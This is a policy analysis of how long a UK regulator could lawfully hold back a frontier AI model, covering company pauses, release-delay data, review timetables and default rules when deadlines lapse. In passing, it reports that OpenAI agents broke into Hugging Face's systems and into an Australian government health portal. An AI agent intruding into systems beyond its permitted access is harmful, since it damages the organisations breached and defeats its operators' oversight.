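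Amodei also faces criticism from both directions. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A final deadline and a default outcome would partly meet that objection, because officials could not then prolong a hold by doing nothing. Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts doubt it would stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. For someone who holds Casar's view, the length of the wait does not matter, because 90 days of study would not make such a system controllable.

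### Delays that companies have imposed on themselves

Anthropic is already trying a shorter version of Amodei's wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Mynavi News reports that it can still use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei suggests that the company may lengthen the period, but he presents the rule as an experiment that it could drop.

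He wants Congress to require a wait between four and six times as long. A company acting alone has a reason to accept a shorter wait, because its rivals keep working during those 14 days. A law would make every frontier developer wait, including those that see no need to.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. This is a serious weakness, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. The legal version would have the same problem unless someone outside the company could see what its researchers were doing. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators employee-like access might make that possible, and Anthropic has already begun to work with some such evaluators.

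The company has also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Staff are using the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, while smaller research projects continue. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that the company will extend it if progress by January is not good enough. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker.

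Tech Trenches doubts the value of a delay that nobody outside Anthropic can check, since outsiders saw neither the original plan nor the work that is supposed to finish first. But the blog notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though the prospectus cannot show whether six weeks was long enough.

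Anthropic has also delayed releases. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead as a result. Selected users had access from April, so for part of that time only wider release was delayed. The delay of about four months was nearly three times as long as the training delay.

Another release pause was in force at the end of November, but accounts of its scope differ. Freedom Bunker describes a pause on new frontier releases in general, whereas Tech Trenches describes a hold on some newer models until the systems that detect misuse improve. The narrower version is more likely, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On either account, the pause ends when Anthropic judges its own safeguards good enough.

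OpenAI paused part of its training in August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. For two weeks, it stopped what it called deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its actions. Axios reported the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Like Anthropic's delay, the pause affected work inside the company, and OpenAI chose when to stop and restart.

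For the longer term, OpenAI favours limits with no fixed length. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a plan within hours of Amodei's essay. Under the plan, a company would have to prove that it could control the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. The wait would last until the developer had good evidence, so it could be short or indefinite.

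Such a rule depends on everyone measuring capability the same way. OpenAI proposes to use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. According to UA.News, OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

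Voluntary delays can show that a company is able to stop for a few weeks and recover. But they are poor evidence of how it would behave under a regulator's hold, because a company can end its own pause when the cost becomes too high.

### How often models reach Britain late

British users sometimes wait for a model even though no regulator has held it back. The GovAI study *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each model's release in the United States with its availability in the European Union and Britain, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

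| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays affecting the highest-ranked model at the time | One, of 71 days | None |

Seven per cent of 375 releases is about 26. The study's total of 68 cases roughly matches the British and European percentages added together, so a model that arrived late in both places appears to count twice.

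The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, seems to have been the obstacle in most of these. Image, audio and video features ran into more difficulty than text. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, and three had no clear explanation. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

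The 71-day delay in Europe applied only to the web app for Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that ranked highest on a widely used capability index during that time. European developers could build products with the model through its programming interface from the same day as Americans.

GovAI's findings are useful evidence that legal uncertainty can keep a product out of a market, but the link to regulation is only as reliable as the companies' public explanations. A company may blame a regulator for a delay that also suited its own timetable. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Its percentages also group a model that arrived a week late with one that never arrived, so they cannot show how long British users typically waited.

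The companies decided when to launch, so these delays were not legal holds. A short, predictable statutory hold might be easier for a developer to plan around than an unresolved question about data protection. A long or unpredictable one could lead it to leave Britain out of the first launch, especially if it earned little of its revenue there.

Delays became less common over time. For the first five months of 2026, the study found no publicly released model that reached Britain or the EU late. It did not count models such as Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, and the period ended just before the US export directive of 12 June. GovAI now suggests that US national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

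## How long a hold on a frontier model could be justified

Most British review periods are longer than the time a frontier model typically remains the best available. The table converts the periods to calendar weeks, excluding pauses, agreed extensions and any wait before the clock starts.

| Review | Legal limit | Calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchases by firms with strategic market status | 5 working days | 1 |
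| Clinical trial, first decision | 30 calendar days | Just over 4 |
| National security, first review | 30 working days | 6 |
| Merger, Phase 1 | 40 working days | 8 |
| Planning, most applications | 8 weeks | 8 |
| Purchase of a financial firm | 60 working days | 12 |
| National security, all fixed periods | 105 working days | 21 |
| Surveillance notice | 180 calendar days | Almost 26 |
| New financial firm, complete application | 6 months | 26 |
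| Merger, Phase 2 | 24 weeks, plus up to 8 | 24 to 32 |

### How quickly models replace each other

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models led it after that, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks and never for as long as 100 days. If a model had to wait eight weeks from the day it was ready, as in a Phase 1 merger review, a better one would usually be out before the hold ended. A 21-week hold would have outlasted every lead since GPT-4's.

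Seven weeks probably understates how long a model stays valuable, because Epoch AI counts even a small rise in the top score as a change of leader. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with an uncertainty of several points on each. Fable 5 therefore never led the index that month, but customers had little reason to think it was weaker. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

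A developer's own release schedule is a better guide to how soon it would lose interest in a model that a regulator was holding back. These are the 2026 release dates for Anthropic's two most capable model lines, from Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's *Announcements* and press reports.

| Line | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 4.6 on 5 February, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July, 5.5 on 22 September | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
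| Fable | 5 on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September, 5.2 on 9 November | 84, 69 |

Anthropic replaced its Opus model every eight weeks on average. It took longer to replace Fable 5, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that the successor, Fable 5.1, costs 25% less to use for typical work. After a 12-week hold, Fable 5 would have gone on sale just as Anthropic launched a better, cheaper model.

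### Fable 5 on the national security clock

Suppose Britain had applied the timetable for national security reviews to AI models, and Anthropic had filed Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its actual launch date. Suppose also that officials had accepted the filing at once, called the model in on the last day of the first review, and used every fixed period in full. The dates are calculated without counting weekends or English bank holidays.

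| Stage | Last day | Models that came out during the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 20 July | GPT-5.6 (selected partners only at first), Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Initial period | 28 August | Claude Opus 5 |
| Additional period | 2 November | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, was a smaller and cheaper model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), so it would hardly have made Fable 5 obsolete. Opus 5 was a more serious rival. Anthropic claimed that it approached Fable 5's abilities in many areas at half the price, according to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Anthropic lansează un nou model de IA*. Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September, the first working day after the initial period. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 a week after the final deadline. CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos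 models as competition heats up* describes it as cheaper again and up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1.

The real delay could have been longer, because officials take a median of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification about an investment. With that wait added, the first review would have ended on 4 August, after Opus 5 was released.

If the regulator had also held each new Anthropic model for the same length of time, at least six would have been under review on 1 November, although a sensible rule might exempt the smaller ones. With a four-week limit, no more than two of these models would ever have been under review at once.

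The example overstates the cost to the developer in one respect, because it counts the hold from the day the model was ready to sell. A developer that expected a hold would file earlier, perhaps when it finished training, and do its own safety testing and launch preparations while the regulator reviewed the model. A six-week hold that starts five weeks before the planned launch delays the launch by one week.

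### Time to test

It is hard to establish how long AISI gets to test a model before release. The Indian Express reported the minister's October announcement that AISI was testing the latest models, but gave no number of days. Without knowing how long testers get and what they have to leave out, Parliament could not tell whether six weeks would be generous or tight. A regulator could easily collect this information by recording when each test began and ended and what the testers did not have time to do.

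The closest thing to a measured example is the US export directive of 12 June, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned officials that the models were vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, so the hold lasted 18 days.

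*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. This shows that a government with good access can reach a decision in about two weeks. It is weaker evidence that two weeks is enough to find an unknown danger, because officials began with a specific warning about a model that Anthropic had launched partly in collaboration with them. Some of the time probably also went on negotiation. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

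The time needed also depends on which version the testers get. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 passes questions on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8. A tester who asked Fable 5, the public version, about hacking might therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 without realising it. A regulator needs the version without those safeguards to learn what the model itself can do, and then has to test the safeguards separately.

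Some dangers take longer to appear than any reasonable hold would last. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Neal Swaelens, who runs an AI security company, pointed out that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal. Extending a pre-release test from four weeks to eight might not catch such behaviour, but continued monitoring after release could. More staff could shorten the tests. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million for AISI.

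### Time to repair

A hold can also give organisations time to fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a model that is good at finding them. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight.

Repairs alone could have justified a hold of about seven weeks at the old speed, but at the new speed they justify little more than one week, provided that the people doing the repairs already know what is wrong. Narayan's figure counts only the time after someone has identified a weakness, and defenders may need the new model to find the weaknesses that it makes easier to exploit. In exercises run by the government's cyber coordination centre, officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 software flaws, which they then fixed. A hold that also applied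 to those officials would have taken away the tool they were using to prepare.

Eight days is probably too optimistic for the whole country. The figure covers systems that a central service monitors, and a small hospital supplier may take much longer. It is also some kind of average, so the worst cases took longer. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An organisation in that position cannot wait a week for a repair, but if it relies on somebody else's software, it may have to wait for the supplier.

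If the first useful results arrive after a week, defenders can start repairs while testing continues. If they have to wait for a full report, two weeks of testing and eight days of repair add up to just over three weeks.

### The case for a short fixed hold

The regulator could hold every frontier model for the same short period, between two and four weeks. Developers could plan around it, and the regulator would not have to argue about which models were worrying before it had tested any. This has some precedent in industry, since Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to develop its successors.

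A four-week hold is still longer than half the median lead on Epoch AI's index. But a developer that files two weeks before it is ready to launch loses only two weeks of sales, and only in the UK. That delay is unlikely to make the model obsolete.

The more serious objection is that a British hold does little if the model is already on sale abroad. A criminal in another country could use it to attack a British hospital on the first day. The US order in June had worldwide effect because Anthropic is an American company and blocked all its customers. A British regulator could not expect the same response. A hold in Britain alone would protect mainly against misuse by people in Britain and accidents in British organisations, such as when a company gives a faulty AI agent access to its network. Those risks justify some delay, but a shorter one than if a British hold could also stop foreign hackers.

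A short hold could also leave British defenders without a model that foreign attackers already have. The regulator could avoid this by letting defenders use the model during the hold. In June the US government allowed about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to return to Mythos 5 before anyone else. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). Altman later said he disliked the government picking the customers. A published list of eligible groups, such as hospitals, energy networks and security companies, would partly address his objection, because officials would not be choosing among rival firms case by case.

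### Holding a model longer because of a finding

A regulator could instead begin with a short hold and extend it only if its tests revealed a particular danger, such as that the model helps a novice to make a dangerous virus or that a common jailbreak defeats its safeguards. Similarly, a minister reviewing an investment needs stronger grounds for each extra period. The regulator would have to tell the developer what it had found, and the extra time would be for fixing that problem and checking the fix.

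In broad terms, officials had a specific concern in the June hold, and they lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to deal with it. Anthropic would have found it much harder to end a hold based on a general worry that the model was too powerful.

A new release causes less trouble for this kind of hold, because the regulator can tie the hold to a flaw instead of a named model. If Fable 5 had a dangerous flaw and Fable 5.1 did not, Anthropic could release Fable 5.1 and abandon the older model. If both had the flaw, the regulator could hold both without repeating all its tests. A hold is harder to justify if the regulator has already allowed a rival model with the same flaw onto the market, because holding the new model would then protect few people.

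A specific finding is also useful outside Britain. The regulator can share it with the American authorities, who have more influence over the developer, and with the companies whose systems are at risk. The developer might then fix the problem for customers everywhere, so a British hold could have an effect abroad that a general waiting period would not. This depends on the developer wanting to sell in Britain enough to fix the problem, since it could otherwise leave the model on sale everywhere else.

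Defenders need special access more under a long hold than a short one. If a model can break into a common type of software, the companies that use that software need to know which flaws the model exploits. According to Mediafax, Anthropic considered Opus 5 close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind it at exploiting them. If the regulator can confirm such a difference, it could give approved defenders a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities while holding back one that is also good at exploiting them.

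Freely available models limit how long this kind of hold would be useful in practice. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* found that since January 2026 the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. After about 17 weeks, a determined user could often get a model of similar general ability without the developer's permission. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* quotes a longer range from Amodei, who says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

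The four-month figure is an average across many skills, so open models may take longer to catch up on a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a virus. A regulator wanting to hold a model beyond four months would need to show that no available model had the same dangerous ability. At present, it would also need to explain what another month would achieve.

### A hold with no fixed limit

The argument for having no limit is that testers cannot know in advance how long they will need to understand an unfamiliar problem, so no fixed date can guarantee that a model is safe. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for its own pauses. It could extend its current six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

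But a company under a regulator's hold cannot choose when to restart, so it has a stronger claim to know when the wait will end. A deadline also does not force the regulator to allow the release of a dangerous model. If the evidence is strong enough, the regulator can prohibit the model on the last day, and the developer can then challenge that decision. The deadline matters only where the regulator is still worried but cannot justify a prohibition.

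In those cases an unlimited hold gradually becomes a ban. Customers would move to newer models, so after a few months the developer would gain little from winning approval and might stop cooperating. The regulator would also have less reason to finish its review, because the decision would matter to fewer people each week. Meanwhile people abroad could use the model, and British defenders without an exemption would not know when to expect it.

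An open-ended hold is easiest to defend before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can reverse that release. But if open-weight models really are about four months behind closed ones, testers have usually had months to study closed models of similar ability. They would still have to check how easily users could remove the safeguards, but the level of capability would not be entirely new to them. This weakens the case for a hold with no time limit, unless the open model is itself at the frontier or British testers have been shut out of the closed ones.

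### When the clock should stop

That happened in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving access to AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them.

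The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official told Politico the government wanted to review the models and secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, but on 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

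If a British regulator had begun a 30-working-day review of Mythos 5.1 on its launch day, the review would have ended on 12 October, and the regulator could have gone that whole time without seeing the model. A law that lets a regulator hold back AI models therefore needs a stop-the-clock rule, but the right rule depends on who caused the delay.

**Refused access.** The clock should not start until the developer provides the model, and it should pause for as long as the developer later withdraws access. This pause needs no cap, because the developer can end it. But the regulator could prolong it by repeatedly finding the access inadequate. Buyers of financial firms complain that the Financial Conduct Authority treats their notices this way. An AI Act could prevent such delays by listing what the developer must hand over: the version without safeguards, the version it plans to sell, its own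 test results and enough computing capacity to run the tests. The regulator could have two working days to confirm that everything works or name what is missing. Later questions would stop the clock only if the developer answered them late.

Developers often adjust a model during testing, sometimes because of what the regulator finds. If every change restarted the clock, a developer would be better off leaving a flaw in place until the hold ended. Tightening safeguards should therefore not normally affect the clock. If the developer retrains the model or loosens its safeguards, five extra working days would allow the regulator to repeat the affected tests. A substantially more capable model would need a new filing, because otherwise a developer could submit a weak model early and replace it with a stronger one on the last day.

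Anthropic's releases show why the law should treat a model and its safeguards separately. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so one set of capability tests could cover both. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it was already planning to make the safeguards block fewer harmless requests, a change that could weaken them without altering the model.

Neither the developer nor the regulator can fix the problem alone when a foreign government blocks British testers' access to a model. If the clock keeps running, the regulator may have to decide without testing the model. If it stops indefinitely, the US government can keep a model out of Britain just by delaying permission for the testers. A pause capped at 20 working days would split the burden of delay. It would have covered the 14 working days between the launches of 22 September and Narayan's announcement, but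 a pause that began with Mythos 5.1 on 1 September would have run out before the announcement.

Once the pause reached its cap, the regulator would have to decide using American test results, the developer's own evidence and any version already on public sale. A developer might find a foreign government's objection convenient, so it should have to produce the order or request in writing. The September block was apparently a request, which a company could in theory have refused. Treating a company's compliance as a voluntary refusal of access would be harsh, since the same government had cut off its foreign customers by order three months earlier. The cap would at least give the company a reason to press for permission, because a decision made without testing could go against it.

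### Lengths that the evidence could support

The hold lengths below run from the day the regulator has full access and exclude permitted pauses. They are rough estimates, and each is valid only if its assumptions are correct.

| Length of hold | What it would be for | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Checking the developer's test results | Independent evaluators have already worked with the model during development |
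| 2 weeks | Running a prepared set of tests | The tests are ready, and the two weeks that US officials spent on Fable 5 are a fair guide |
| 4 weeks | Testing, then a round of repairs | Repairs take about eight days, and defenders can use the model during the hold |
| 8 to 12 weeks | Fixing a serious problem and testing the fix | Tests have found a specific danger, and similar models with the same flaw are not already on sale in Britain |
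| Up to 17 weeks | Keeping a dangerous ability out of general use while defences improve | No open-weight model has the same ability, and the United States is also holding the model back |

The evidence supports a hold of at most four weeks for a model in which nobody has yet found anything wrong. That allows about two weeks for tests, just over one for organisations to fix weaknesses and a few days for a decision. The estimate is sensitive to Narayan's figure, because if organisations outside central government still need 50 days to fix a weakness, testing and repair together would take about nine weeks. A hold that long would outlast a frontier model's typical lead and would be hard to justify while attackers abroad could already use the same model. Where repairs are slow, giving the affected organisations early access and help with the work would probably do more good than keeping everyone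 else waiting.

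## What should happen when the time runs out

Suppose a four-week hold on a new model ends on a Friday. The developer has answered every question, but the regulator has not finished its tests. Parliament has to decide in advance whether a developer in this position can launch on Monday. UK law deals with late decisions in five ways.

| Outcome | UK example | Can the applicant go ahead? | What the authority can still do |
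|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | Purchase of a financial firm | Yes | Object to the owner later |
| Loss of the power to act | Phase 1 of a merger review | Yes, but without a clearance | Nothing that requires a Phase 2 reference |
| Deemed refusal with appeal | Ordinary planning application | No, but it can appeal | Decide late, if the applicant waits |
| Silence in the statute | Application to start a new financial firm | No | Decide late |
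| Refund | Planning fee after 16 or 26 weeks | No | Decide late |

Parliament could combine a refund with any of the other options. It could also send late cases to a minister or a court, or end the hold but let the regulator restrict the model afterwards.

### How deadlines change a regulator's work

Lawmakers usually know less about a subject than the agency that regulates it. They often cannot tell the agency what to decide, so they set a deadline instead. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines made US agencies act only modestly faster. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to issue rules without the usual public comment beforehand.

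Gersen and O'Connell argue that deadlines also draw resources away from work that has no deadline and can lower the quality of decisions. The evidence is American and largely about general rules, so it may not apply fully to the approval of a single product. But a British AI regulator would face the same problem with resources. If it had four weeks to review each new model and no deadline for monitoring the models already on sale, it would probably take staff from monitoring whenever a big release arrived.

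Late decisions are also common. Mastrodimos (2023) reports that US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many they met, but the number missed is still a good reason to plan for late decisions.

### When silence lets the model out

Under deemed approval, an official who cannot finish in time can avoid approving an untested model by rushing the remaining tests, refusing approval, or declaring the filing incomplete. A rushed test may miss something, and a refusal needs reasons that will survive an appeal. Declaring the filing incomplete requires only one missing document, so it is probably the most tempting choice unless the law limits it.

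The developer gains by answering slowly and leaving out anything the regulator hasn't asked for. It can also file several models at once. If it files a flagship model and two smaller ones on the same day, and the regulator has only enough staff to test one properly, the other two could go on sale untested. The law could discourage this by giving the regulator a fixed number of extra days when a developer files more than one substantially new model within a fortnight. Versions that share an underlying model could go in a single filing.

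Deemed approval can also cause disputes about whether it has happened. In a 2022 case published on BAILII, a tribunal let licence applicants argue that they had gained their licences by default because a council had not decided within a reasonable time. An AI law could avoid that dispute by requiring the regulator to state in its acceptance notice the date the time limit expires.

Losing the power to act is more dangerous, because the regulator could not stop the model even if its tests found a serious flaw the next day. An official who knew this would have a strong reason to prohibit any doubtful model on day 27 and finish the tests later. Justice Antonin Scalia once argued that a US agency that misses its deadline for making a rule loses the authority to make it. According to Open Casebook, which publishes American teaching materials, his argument did not prevail. That approach would be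 particularly bad for AI safety, because the public would suffer the consequences of the regulator's mistake.

### When silence keeps the hold in place

Deemed refusal removes the developer's reason to stall, and the developer would gain nothing by filing applications for several models at once. But the regulator has less reason to finish, and might let a hard case expire rather than write reasons for refusing it.

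An AI developer appealing against a deemed refusal would also need a decision within days, from someone able to test a frontier model. The *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* guarantees applicants at least 28 days after the deadline to appeal. If AISI is the only body in Britain that can test these models, the appeal will have to wait for the same staff who missed the first deadline. Deemed refusal would therefore work only if the appeal body had its own testers or could hire independent ones at short notice.

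If an Act does not say what happens when the time runs out, the regulator is under even less pressure to decide, because the developer has no refusal to appeal and can only ask a court to order a decision.

Sylvester (2024) nevertheless prefers court enforcement to what American lawyers call *hammer provisions*, deadlines with an automatic consequence. Sylvester wants judges to apply ordinary deadlines strictly, and argues that both supporters and critics of strong agencies should welcome this. That is reasonable for a regulation that will last for years, because a few months in court are a small part of its life, but a frontier model might be out of date before the hearing.

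A refund would hardly matter to a developer that spends billions of pounds on computing. It might still influence the regulator, but perhaps for the worse, because if the regulator pays its testers from fees, each refund leaves it less money for the next review. Paying refunds from the sponsoring department's budget would put the cost on the department whose ministers set the regulator's funding.

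### Passing the decision to somebody else

Planning law already allows the Secretary of State to direct a council to hand over an application. This doesn't happen automatically when the council is late, but an AI law could make it automatic when the regulator is.

A minister could decide within a day and would have to defend the decision in Parliament. But the minister would have only the same incomplete test results as the regulator, and would be easier for the developer or a foreign government to lobby. Officials could also avoid deciding a politically awkward case by letting the deadline pass. The developer might save its best evidence for the minister, unless the law limited the minister to evidence the regulator had already seen.

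A judge would be harder to lobby but could not tell from a half-finished set of tests whether a model was safe. The judge could more easily decide whether the evidence so far justified holding the model for another week. Having to persuade a judge of this by the last day would give the regulator a good reason to write up its findings as it went along.

Referral to a minister or a court would need its own deadline and default outcome. Otherwise the developer would have a second decision-maker to wait for.

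### Ending the hold but keeping the power to act

The hold could lapse at the deadline, and the regulator could still restrict the model later. The CMA's five-day hold on certain share purchases by large digital firms works this way, because the CMA can still investigate after the five days.

Letting the hold lapse removes most of the pressure on officials to refuse a model because time is running out, since they can finish the tests while it is on sale. But if a lapse has few consequences for the regulator, unfinished reviews may become normal. The law would need to require the regulator to complete its tests soon afterwards and publish the outcome.

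Developers would still benefit from answering slowly, so the clock should stop when an answer is late. After launch, they might try to make it expensive to withdraw the model. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) describes how Facebook won clearance to buy WhatsApp in 2014 and later began integrating the two platforms, which made a break-up more costly. An AI developer could similarly encourage hospitals and banks to build their systems around a model in its first fortnight. During that fortnight, the law could require the developer to warn customers that the review is unfinished and to keep its previous model available.

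The threat of withdrawal can also improve a product before launch. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three ways of controlling a risky product: approval in advance, a power to withdraw it, and liability for harm. In the paper's mathematical model, a firm that faces withdrawal has an incentive to test for longer, because a stronger product is likely to stay on the market longer. The model has only one firm, though, and a developer racing against rivals might launch early anyway.

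Parliament would also have to decide whether a lapsed hold protects the developer from being sued. American law is divided on whether even actual approval gives that protection. In 2008 the Supreme Court protected makers of approved medical devices from some claims, but the next year it refused similar protection for approved drugs. Henry and colleagues think such protection is justified only when a product brings large benefits to people other than its maker. The case for protection is much weaker when the regulator ran out of time without approving the model.

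### The cost of release and the cost of waiting

The expected harm from letting an unreviewed model through is the chance that it is dangerous multiplied by the harm that later action could not undo. Holding the model back loses the value of access for each day of delay, and that value includes more than the developer's sales. Wu (2025) cites a 1980 American judgment in which the court pointed out that slow decisions can also deprive competitors and the public of opportunities.

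Suppose the regulator needs ten more days. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| | Model served online | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Daily value of access, compared with existing models | £2 million | £2 million |
| Cost of ten days' delay | £20 million | £20 million |
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 1% | 1% |
| Total harm if it is dangerous and nobody intervenes | £10 billion | £10 billion |
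| Share of that harm that later action could not undo | 5% | 100% |
| Expected cost of release | £5 million | £100 million |
| Cheaper choice | Let the hold lapse | Keep the hold |

The two columns differ only in the share of harm that later action could not undo, and that difference reverses the result. The break-even share is 20%, so it would be better to keep holding the online model too if more than that share of its harm would happen before the regulator could withdraw it.

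The chance of danger also matters, but the regulator does not need to know it precisely. With these numbers, holding back the online model is worthwhile only if the chance is above 4%, and holding back the weights only if it is above 0.2%. If the chance is between those figures, the regulator should let the online model launch but hold back the weights. This is useful because officials can find out how a developer plans to release a model much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster.

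The comparison assumes that the unfinished tests would find the danger and that the hold would prevent the harm. A hold on weights may not prevent it, because people in Britain can download weights published abroad. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the hold prevents an expected £10 million of harm at a cost of £20 million, so it is no longer worthwhile. The strongest argument for a long hold on weights therefore depends on the developer delaying their release worldwide or other countries holding them back too.

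Ottaviani and Wickelgren reach a related result with a more general model, in which a regulator can either block an activity before it starts or allow it, learn its effects and then decide whether to undo it. The regulator should undo the activity only when the harm to society in each period, multiplied by the weight given to the future, is greater than the cost of undoing it. It should block the activity in advance only if the expected benefit is negative and the cost of undoing it is above a certain threshold.

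In their model, greater uncertainty raises that threshold. If the average expected effect stays the same but the possible outcomes are further apart, the regulator learns more by watching what happens, provided that it can still easily reverse course. This supports letting a hold lapse for an online AI model. A longer future also raises the threshold, because the regulator has more time to benefit from what it learns. The case for letting the hold lapse is therefore weaker if the AI model will be obsolete in two months, unless the lessons apply to the next one.

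The rule against blocking anything with a positive expected benefit is too strict for a short hold. It comes from a theoretical model in which the regulator learns nothing while it blocks an activity. During a hold on an AI model, testers can keep working. A ten-day delay can be sensible even for an AI model that is probably beneficial, if those days could reveal a rare but very serious danger.

### A default that depends on risk

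The simplest way to use these results would be to let holds lapse for low-risk models and continue for high-risk ones. Some models would then reach customers sooner, and officials could spend their time on those that could do the most harm. Clinical trials had a default that varied with risk until April 2026, and councils still use one for licences. Hillingdon Council's *Tacit consent* allows applicants to act as if approved when the council is late, except where the application could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. Ealing Council's *EU Services Directive Tacit Authorisation Policy* also lists licence categories for which silence is not consent.

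A graded default requires the regulator to know a model's risk on the first day, before it has done the tests meant to measure that risk. Developers would design their filings to fall into the lenient category. Officials would tend to choose the strict category whenever they were unsure, because it leaves them in control. If they put almost every frontier model in the strict category, grading the default would add paperwork and change little.

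Councils avoid much of this problem by sorting licences by type of activity, so they do not have to estimate how dangerous each applicant is. An AI regulator could similarly sort models by whether a release can be reversed. On the first day it could ask:

- whether the developer will publish the weights or keep them on servers it controls
- whether other companies will host copies, and whether the developer can make them stop
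- how well the developer and those companies protect the weights from theft
- whether a similarly capable model is already available to download

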